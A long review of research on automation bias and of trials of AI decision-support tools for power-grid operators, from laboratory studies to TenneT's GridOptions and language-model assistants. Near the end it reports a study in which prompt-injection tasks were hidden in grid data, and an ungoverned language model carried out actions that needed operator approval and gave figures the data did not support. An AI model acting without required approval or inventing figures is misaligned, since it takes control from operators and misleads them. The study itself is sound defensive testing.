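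People miss far more automation failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures, but transmission operators rarely have just one task during a disturbance.

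### What automation leaves for the operator

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators must therefore take over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions. Yet they have had little recent practice, because the automation has been doing the ordinary work. Between failures, their job is to watch for rare events, which people do badly.

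Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which later operators would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

This argument is based on reasoning about the job rather than on an experiment, and it applies to some grid tools more than others. An operator who reads a demand forecast still decides what to do about it, but one who has approved a tool's recommended switching for five years may have lost the habit of working out which capacitor would help.

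In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose routes in a simulated car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had used full automation knew the basic facts as well as those who had worked manually, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people watching the system's answers instead of working out their own, which engineers call being out of the loop.

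After the failure, people also took longer to decide. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found the greatest loss in a group whose system carried out its own plan once the person agreed. Asking for a person's approval therefore does not guarantee that the person stays actively involved.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Complacency usually meant watching an automated process too little, and automation bias meant relying too heavily on a computer's advice when making decisions. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention, affected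 experts as well as novices, and did not go away with simple practice.

Complacency and automation bias overlap but differ. Suppose a tool for the Seattle–Renton network wrongly treats line 3 as in service and advises the operator to do nothing. An operator who accepts this advice without looking at line 3's meter is complacent and also makes an automation-bias error. An operator who sees the meter at zero but still decides the tool must be right makes the same error despite having checked. More frequent checking would help only the operator who did not look.

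Professionals make such errors too. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. After several trials of correct advice, an automated aid gave one group a wrong answer and another no answer. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

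While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Losing it made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. A plausible reason is that people can see when an answer is missing and know to work the problem out themselves, but have no such cue when the answer is wrong.

The result is reassuring about tools that visibly stop working, but less so about a tool that silently fails to flag an overload.

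### Two experiments on checking

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked as well as whether they got the answer right. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They had to identify faults affecting the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking valve, order the right repair and keep conditions stable for the minute the repair took. They also had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

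The students were split into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, which the students then carried out. The fourth group's aid carried out the actions itself once the student approved. The students had several hours of training and passed a test, and the researchers warned those with an aid that it could be wrong and that they should check it.

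Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks of six faults each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got an extra one wrong. The readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer recorded every reading they looked at.

Students with the aid identified nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. They were also faster and reported less workload. But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students using it followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified that fault correctly.

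The aid still improved average accuracy. The aided students identified about 98% of the 19 faults in the middle blocks, assuming everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one, compared with about 91% for the unaided students. If students had followed wrong advice at the same rate, an aid that was right more than about 79% of the time would also have raised average accuracy. Average accuracy is a poor guide for a grid, though, because one wrong switching action can do more harm than many slow diagnoses.

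Over the three blocks, the students continued to open about 93% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. They cut back on readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort. They missed more of the necessary steps when checking took more work, completing 98% for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which required them to try a control action and watch the effect. Most of the omissions on complex faults came from students whose aid carried out the repair for them.

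Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked without taking in what they saw.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all of whom used the aid that carried out repairs. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and seen.

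| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, no earlier error | Followed it, one earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these four reported the normal nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied, although the actual flow was much lower. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had similar trouble recalling the readings.

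A log that shows an operator opened the right display is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the advice. (False recall could also arise after the decision, but it was much rarer among those who had decided correctly.)

Students did not make more errors after a longer run of correct advice, which does not fully fit the usual account of complacency growing over time. The table shows slightly fewer errors after the longer run, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Whether the student had ever seen the aid fail did matter. About 20% of those who had not seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had.

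Seeing a failure early also made students check more from then on. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Slides published by the National Academies also distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and describe the correlation between them as often low. A utility that surveyed its operators' trust in a tool would therefore not learn much about whether they check it.

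The size of the effect is uncertain. With the same type of aid and no earlier failure, 36% of students followed the wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 20% in the other. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with a very similar task in which the figure ranged from 21% to 75%. They caution that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce habits that develop over months or years. Someone who has used a tool daily for three years could well check less than these students, who had just heard a warning.

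### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

A more recent experiment resembled a control room more closely and used modern AI. It used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with 80 possible alarms, process diagrams and written procedures. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report that the full study had 92 participants in four groups, which received different combinations of alarm sorting, on-screen procedures and AI advice. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff, and their average age was 25.

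*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) provides the main comparison, between 23 people without AI advice and 25 with it. Both groups had on-screen procedures, so the difference was that the second group also had a box of AI suggestions.

The software behind the box used a probabilistic model of the plant, built largely from physical equations. With the controls on automatic, for example, the model predicted that nitrogen would enter the methanol tank at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the measured flow was much lower, the software searched for a fault that would explain the difference. It then compared the expected costs of possible actions over the next ten minutes and might recommend switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), proposed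 an exact value, such as 5.6, which the software showed only if it fell within the recommended range.

Participants had an hour of training and then handled three faults. In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control on the tank failed. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow-starting backup. In scenario 3, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on the repair.

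| | Average reaction time without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Scenario 2 | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Scenario 3 | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

Reaction time was the time participants took to switch the relevant control to manual. The AI group also got better overall ratings in the first two scenarios, based on how quickly they restored the pressure. In the alarm flood, they were not significantly faster or better overall. The AI therefore helped most in the easier scenarios, though times varied so widely within each group that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit in the flood.

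The researchers measured situation awareness during and after each scenario. At three points during the scenario, they used a version of SPAM to ask participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what result they expected. Afterward, participants rated their own awareness with SART. The AI group scored significantly lower on the SPAM questions overall and on those about monitoring and intervention, but not on those about planning. Self-ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the AI group appeared to understand less without realizing it.

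Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to over-reliance on the AI. Time may also explain them, because someone who starts to deal with a fault after 63 seconds has had less chance to study it than someone who takes more than four minutes. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a second analysis of the experiment, found that people in the AI group who acknowledged its suggestions more often tended to score higher on the live questions. If following the AI reduced awareness, the opposite would seem more likely. But generally attentive people may have both acknowledged more suggestions and scored higher, so this correlation doesn't rule out over-reliance.

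The two analyses also disagree in places. Abbas and colleagues found the AI group faster and more accurate but rated its overall performance below that of the group without AI. They report increased situation awareness in the abstract but lower situation awareness in the results.

The evidence that AI reduced workload is also limited. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and of the six scales, only frustration was significantly lower with AI. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later analysed body measurements from 41 participants, with most measurements adjusted for each person's baseline. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group, which the researchers interpret as lower mental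 load. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so the difference could partly reflect which part of the screen people looked at.

Some participants hardly relied on the AI. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when short of time. Several did not notice its suggestions immediately. Others tried to follow both the procedures and the AI, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. An average for the AI group therefore combines people who relied on it heavily with people who ignored it.

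The experiment is evidence that advice can speed up a response while awareness falls, but it can't show how many people would have caught a bad suggestion, because none of the three scenarios included deliberately wrong advice.

### Doctors and language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

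Because every doctor had access to AI advice, the study measures how much worse they did with wrong advice than with right advice, but it can't show whether they would have done better with none. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but this matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it might explain them more persuasively.

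### Does more automation make failures worse?

Engineers often describe automation by which of four steps it performs: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On the grid, a tool might display line flows, diagnose why a line tripped, recommend raising generation at Renton, or make that change once the operator approves. The degree of automation is higher when a tool covers later steps or does more of the work within a step.

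In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had poorer situation awareness and coped less well when the automation failed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this trade-off to felling a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. In the meta-analysis, the harm seemed most likely once a tool went from analysing information to choosing an action.

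In a 2001 study, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two aids with pilots. One told pilots whether ice was forming on the wing or the tail, and the other also told them what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended actions.

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment only partly supports the idea. The students whose aid carried out repairs were the fastest while it worked. When they had to work manually again, they were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. They were no more likely than the others to accept the wrong diagnosis, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. Five of them accepted it, compared with six students whose aid only diagnosed faults and seven whose aid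 also listed actions.

In their 2020 paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the idea that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance during failures. They varied the degree of automation for trained nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator and did not find this trade-off. They questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to professionals doing complicated work.

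Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the predicted trade-off. A proper test needs extra automation that helps in normal running, so that there is a benefit for a failure to reverse, and that sometimes fails in a way that surprises people, so that there is an error to miss. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence from professionals, and an effect measured mostly in students may not be equally large in experienced crews.

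Grid control rooms are staffed much more like the nuclear simulator than the student laboratory. Operators are certified, know their network and work beside colleagues, and a reliability coordinator may run a separate analysis. These are good reasons to expect operators to catch some errors that students would miss.

The advice itself has more in common with the laboratory tasks, and in one way it is harder to monitor. A tool that recommends how to clear a predicted overload is choosing actions, and Onnasch and colleagues found harm most likely when automation reaches that stage. Checking its advice can mean searching several displays and running a new study, whereas the students could confirm a simple diagnosis by opening two readings. A nuclear operator who takes a wrong action will often see the plant respond badly, but a transmission operator who follows wrong advice about a contingency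 may see nothing, because the line in question usually stays in service. That operator could rely on a faulty tool for months without seeing it fail, which is the experience that made the Berlin students check more carefully.

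## What happened when grid operators worked with AI assistants?

Few studies have tested AI advice on grid operators, and nearly all the detailed published results come from two of them. PNNL, a US national laboratory, tested one person. TenneT, which runs the transmission grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, tested eight. Neither test included a convincing wrong recommendation to see who would follow it, as Manzey and colleagues' experiment with students did. Most other work on AI assistants for control rooms consists of proposals, designs and software tests without operators.

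### One engineer and a neural network

ACAT is PNNL's tool for clearing the violations that contingency analysis finds. To train it, the developers simulated many patterns of load and generation on one power grid, ran contingency analysis on each, and fed the results to a neural network. When a new violation appears, an algorithm compares the present state of the grid with states known to be stable and works out steps to reach one of them. The neural network checks whether those steps would cause new violations, and the software then lists the steps as text on a large monitor. The version PNNL tested was an early prototype that covered only line and transformer outages on a single grid with a fixed layout.

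The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a research engineer, not a working operator. He had a doctorate in power systems, had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control room operation. He worked alone in PNNL's replica control room, playing the transmission operator, the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator at once.

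After a training session on a simulated 118-bus network that was new to him, he worked through seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT on different days. He could test solutions on a study console before applying them on a second console that represented the live grid. He also had a paper operations manual and was free to ignore ACAT.

The table gives Wenskovitch and colleagues' main results. The action penalty measures how much the operator changed on the simulated live grid, so a lower number means a smaller intervention. He repeated three scenarios without ACAT, and the table uses his first unaided attempt of each.

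| Scenario | Seconds taken, without / with ACAT | Action penalty, without / with ACAT | Workload according to heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | Not analysed |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | Higher with ACAT |
| Overloaded lines (easy) | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | Mixed |
| Lost transformer, south (medium) | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | Higher without ACAT |
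| Voltage at risk on long lines (medium) | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | Higher with ACAT |
| Lost transformer, west (medium) | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | Higher with ACAT on some measures |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | Higher with ACAT |

The zero in the first row is a trial he solved from memory. In the other six scenarios he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it, but the difference is not statistically significant. Lack of practice could also explain why he was slower with ACAT in the overloaded-lines, long-lines and blackout scenarios, because he did those with ACAT first. He was slower on his second attempt in only two scenarios, and those results conflict. He took almost twice as long with ACAT on the southern transformer, which he had already solved, but half as long with ACAT on the western transformer, which he was solving for the first time.

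The quick result in the west was poor. The operator found a solution on the study console that cleared every violation, but on the live console he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident he didn't need it. The grid ended up further outside its limits than after his unaided attempt. There is no evidence that ACAT's advice caused the omission, but a utility that measured only speed would have counted this trial as a success for the tool.

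Heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises, suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios and, on some measures, in a fourth. In three of those four, the operator first faced the problem with ACAT, so the problem's novelty rather than ACAT's advice may have raised his workload. Variability also fell during trials, mostly between the third and fifth minute, and the trial with ACAT was longer in the long-lines and blackout scenarios.

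His ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire hardly differed between the two conditions. The biggest gap was in the southern transformer scenario, where he rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with ACAT. This was the only scenario in which the heart-rate data clearly indicated less work with ACAT, so the two measures contradict each other there. He also gave his own performance the top mark in every scenario, including those in which he left equipment outside its limits.

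The action penalty was lower with ACAT in two scenarios, higher in four and about the same in one. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude from the two lower penalties that the tool objectively helped, which is a generous reading. For the southern transformer, the operator's penalty fell from 369 to 182 with ACAT, but it was also lower, at 285, when he repeated the scenario unaided, so practice may explain part of the drop. For high voltage in the west, his score with ACAT was identical to his score on an unaided repeat (295.57), which suggests that he used the same solution twice. The companion paper reports that he often disregarded ACAT's recommendations, and his results in those cases can't be credited to them.

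ACAT should have helped most in the blackout scenario, because the contingency analysis software failed to solve and the operator had only the manual and, in one of the two trials, ACAT. He cleared every violation with ACAT and nearly all of them without it, and the version of the scenario with ACAT required more intervention. He still trusted ACAT far less than the manual.

After each trial he rated ACAT or the operating procedures on a five-point scale for reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. In five of the seven scenarios ACAT scored lower on all five measures, with averages between 1.7 and 2.3 against 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. In his first trial he had rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but those ratings dropped by the next trial and then settled. Of the statements about ACAT's understandability,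 he agreed least with the one that he understood how it would help with the decisions he had to make.

The interview explains much of this. He said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each step. It recommended load shedding too often and raising generation too rarely, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant. He solved every scenario without cutting off any customers. He said he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability.

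His doubts seem justified, since he could see for himself that the tool kept proposing the last resort. The study can't show whether operators would rely too much on a better tool, because ACAT's poor advice was easy to spot and the worrying errors are those that look like good practice.

### What the penalty scores count

A second PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), develops the scoring further, this time with results from operations engineering staff on the same 118-bus network. The scoring uses two kinds of penalty.

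The system penalty measures the problems that remain on the grid. It is zero when every voltage and line flow is within limits, and it rises in straight-line segments of different steepness as they move further outside. The researchers used Weber's law as a guide for its shape. This is a finding in psychology that the smallest difference people notice in something grows in proportion to its size.

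The action penalty measures the cost and risk of corrective actions, since moving generation costs money and every breaker operation carries a small risk of equipment failure. Its discrete part counts separate operations, such as switching a capacitor or starting a generator. Its continuous part adds up both increases and decreases in output. If an operator raises one plant by 50 megawatts, lowers another by 50 and switches in one capacitor, the continuous part covers 100 megawatts of change and the discrete part covers one operation.

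Participants reduced the total system penalty in 85% of scenarios. With ACAT's help, their continuous action penalty was no higher than without it in 57% of scenarios, and lower than that of ACAT's own solution in 83%.

The 57% is very weak evidence that teaming people with ACAT helps. It includes ties, and people working with ACAT did worse on this score in the other 43%. Four scenarios out of seven would give 57%, and five out of six would give 83%, so both figures may come from only a few trials. If advice made no difference and each scenario were a coin toss, the assisted person would still come out ahead in at least four of seven half the time.

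The score also doesn't measure whether the action worked. An operator who did nothing would have an action penalty of zero and get the best score, so the comparison is meaningful only between solutions that clear the violations about equally well. The 83% figure is somewhat more persuasive because it fits the interview. ACAT tended to propose drastic steps, and a skilled operator could find milder ones. The evidence that operators improved on ACAT's solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that ACAT improved on theirs.

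### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

TenneT's GridOptions is a more mature tool, and operators use it in a working control room. It proposes ways to avoid congestion, where a line or transformer would have to carry more power than it safely can, up to 24 hours ahead. It mainly suggests changing how lines connect inside substations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room.

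GridOptions searches for a varied set of good strategies and scores each on several goals, whereas most optimisation software looks for one best answer. In a hypothetical case, one strategy might remove every overload with six switching actions, while another removes most of them with two. The tool does not carry out any actions itself. The operator compares the options, with evidence for and against each, and decides what to do.

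In a typical session, the operator first chooses which forecast to load. An overview table then shows, hour by hour, what will happen if nobody acts. The operator finds the congested hours, opens a second table to see which lines or transformers are overloaded and by how much, and then adds the proposed strategies to the overview. The operator picks the most promising strategy, checks its effect on individual lines, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move.

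*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports individual tests in the control room with all eight senior operators who used the tool. Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and went through 11 small tasks. Four operators did every task without help, two needed to ask a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task.

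Three of the eight then worked through broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, and afterwards these participants rated workload and usability. The researchers picked two of them because they had done very well on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. They picked the third, who had done less well, to see whether weaker performance made a difference.

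| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

These are good scores for an interface. Task success means that an operator could find the right table or button, with or without a hint. It doesn't measure whether the operator chose a good strategy, and because nobody did the tasks without the tool, we can't tell whether it led to better strategies. The trust score is largely about AI in general. The operators had little experience of AI tools, were neutral about relying on them, disagreed about how much explanation they needed, and were fairly positive about what AI could do for their work.

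The workload score of 0.0 is hard to believe. Three operators each rated six scales, so all 18 ratings, including those for mental demand and effort, must have been at the bottom. If one operator had marked one scale a single step higher, the average would have been about 0.6. Viebahn and colleagues describe the ratings as "very low", which is not the same as zero. There may have been a scoring error, or the three experts may have found a calm demonstration so easy that they marked the bottom of every scale. In either case, the score doesn't show TenneT how much effort the tool takes when the wind is strong and the phone is ringing.

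The paper also reports a mean usability score of 91.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a smaller oddity. The standard questionnaire yields scores in steps of 2.5, so three scores with that mean can't all be the same, and their standard deviation must be at least 1.2. The high usability rating is probably real, but the decimals are unreliable.

In the recordings, the three operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers had expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to move. Experienced people save time this way, and it did no harm here. But this habit deserves more attention than the scores, because the drawing is also where an operator would notice a wrong switching action.

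The test of GridOptions did not include a case in which the AI's options were poor, so it did not show whether operators would catch its mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest testing whether operators would detect and deal with such cases and whether results would change under stress. The evaluation does show that operators can use GridOptions and like it.

### What a perfect score from eight operators would prove

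Suppose TenneT had slipped one bad option into the test and all eight operators had rejected it. That would have been encouraging, but less conclusive than it sounds. If operators miss such an error with probability *m*, independently of one another, the chance that all eight catch it is (1 − *m*)⁸. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

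(1 − m)⁸ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

So even if no misses were observed, the true miss rate could be as high as about 31%. The same formula gives the limits for other numbers of operators.

| Operators tested, all of whom catch the error | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, about a fifth of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis. If operators made this error at the same rate, there would still be about a 17% chance that none of the eight operators in a test would make it.

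The eight people at TenneT were everyone who used the tool, so a test would show exactly how its users handled that error on that day. TenneT would presumably also want to know how they would handle a different error next winter, and how their successors would. Eight people are a small sample for answering those questions.

Planting several errors for each operator would add information, but less than planting each error for a different operator, because one person's answers tend to be similar and people check more carefully after they catch a tool making a mistake. Reaching 59 operators would probably require several companies to run the same test.

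### TenneT's design for a two-way tool

TenneT's next published step was a design study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). It starts from a limitation of GridOptions. Operators can choose among the tool's proposals, but they can't give the tool instructions such as "keep this substation as it is and try again".

In two sessions in the control room, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the weather is uncertain, whereas just after a line trips, the situation is clear but they have no time.

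Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a separate script for each case. After a sudden outage, the operator gives the software a region to focus on and a five-minute limit, and it returns a few options with their trade-offs. For problems later the same day, the operator and software go back and forth to build a plan in stages, so that further actions are ready if the forecast worsens. For the next day, the operator picks two conflicting forecasts and has the software find remedies for each, then test each remedy against the other forecast. They envision a screen that shows all this on one timeline, from the present to 48 hours ahead.

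Testing each remedy against the other forecast is sensible, and the scripts are specific enough to build from and criticise, but they contain no performance measurements. The designers wrote both sides of the conversation, so the operator always asks for the right thing and the software always returns something useful. Greitzer and Podmore's scripted blackout recovery had the same weakness. Koster's thesis on the same project adds expert feedback, which is a reasonable check on the final design but does not test a working tool.

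A trial would need to examine whether operators steer the software away from the right remedy, a risk that one-way advice doesn't have. An operator who tells the software to search only region X will get the best answer in region X. If the right remedy is in a neighboring region, that instruction will exclude it, but the options on the screen will still look complete.

### From RTE's assistant to AINETUS

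RTE, the French transmission operator, began publishing on AI assistants earlier. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argued that operators faced more information, uncertainty, applications and coordination than before, and that adding more monitoring screens could not keep up. They proposed rethinking the whole interface between operator and machine. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another proposal by Marot's group, in which software alerts operators in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that they aren't handed a crisis at the last moment.

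The French research institute IRT SystemX then built some of this. Its *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* describes a project called CAB ("Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant"), which produced the InteractiveAI platform. The institute transferred the technology to RTE, among others. The platform also became the foundation of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, in which RTE and TenneT take part.

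AI4REALNET has the most explicit plans for testing with people. By September 2025, the project's partners had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Union's project summary on CORDIS. They had also written protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, and built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks to test how the AI responds. The summary gives no results from operators.

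The project's publications don't fill the gap. Many of those that CORDIS lists concern algorithms, such as ways to train software to reconfigure substations or to detect when that software is about to fail. The only user test on a power grid in the list is the GridOptions evaluation, which involved eight operators and included no bad advice.

LF Energy, an open-source organisation, now hosts the project's power-grid software separately under the name AINETUS. Its page, *AINETUS*, classes the software as a "sandbox" project. The main components are software agents, trained by reinforcement learning, that suggest how to reconnect substations or shift generation to relieve congestion. Other parts estimate how uncertain a suggestion is and try to explain it. LF Energy lists alarm management among future uses. It says the tools improve situational awareness and reduce cognitive load, but those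 remain aims until someone measures the effects.

In *AINETUS*, a presentation to LF Energy, project coordinator Bessa said that the partners planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. He listed software releases for March and September 2026 and for March 2027, when the project ends. No trial of AINETUS with grid operators appears to have been published. One component deserves a trial soon because it predicts when the AI agent will fail, which could give operators the cue they lack when a tool is wrong but shows no sign of it. It could also become another source of false alarms, and only a test with people would show whether it helps.

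### Language-model assistants

Several groups have built assistants, including the alarm assistants from EPRI and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, that take requests from an operator or engineer in ordinary language. These groups have tested the software far more than they have studied the people using it.

NREL's eGridGPT is mainly a concept. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that coordinates other programs, supported by a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid), and a screen that rearranges itself to suit the question. NREL interviewed people from grid operators, utilities, regulators and software vendors, who also reviewed the report. Their views shaped the proposal, but the report contains no experiment in which operators used the system.

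*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a first working version of software for the studies that inform operating decisions. AI agents use it to run simulations on a grid model and summarise the results. The paper outlines how one might evaluate this testbed, but there has been no trial with operators yet.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports the most thorough software test, which connected a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network through a layer of ordinary software. The model may only choose an analysis tool and fill in its settings. The layer blocks any tool that is not on an approved list, stops the model after a fixed number of steps, and carries out actions with outside effects only after the operator approves them. It also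 inserts every number in the answer directly from the calculation, so the model can't invent one.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, some of them hostile, such as instructions hidden in the grid data. Across 1,416 runs with four different language models, the layer enforced its rules every time. When they removed the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, and the data supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. This is strong evidence for putting such rules in separate software instead of relying on the model to follow them.

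Mylonas and colleagues put the reliability of the rules at 99.8% or better, using the same formula that gives 31% for eight operators. Software can be tested 1,416 times without arranging shift cover. But these runs were 118 tasks repeated 12 times, so the figure is better evidence of reliability on those tasks than on requests nobody anticipated.

In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the main model picked the wrong source or setting and the error got through. It fetched the generation forecast when asked for the next day's total load, read the solar column when asked about wind, and simulated the hour next to the one requested. Every number it gave was real but did not match the question. If that rate held in use, an operator who asked 40 questions in a shift would have about a three-in-four chance of getting at least one such answer. The four models were small ones that the researchers ran on their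 own hardware, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors.

Mylonas and colleagues argue that these errors are visible because each number appears with its label, time and source. No operators took part, so the study did not test whether they would read the labels. In their next study, the researchers plan to have the same people work in a simulated control room with and without the assistant, and to measure speed, errors and how well trust matches reliability. They also want to see whether operators catch the wrong-source answers, which no test so far has measured.

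At least one grid operator already uses such tools. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of an industry panel, reports that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, has moved a team of AI agents for outage management from experiment into daily use. Daily use suggests that staff find the tools worth having, which ACAT did not achieve. However, it doesn't show how well staff check the output, and CAISO does not appear to have published a test of that. If CAISO logs which suggestions staff accept, change or reject, and later establishes which were wrong, it can count the errors that staff missed.

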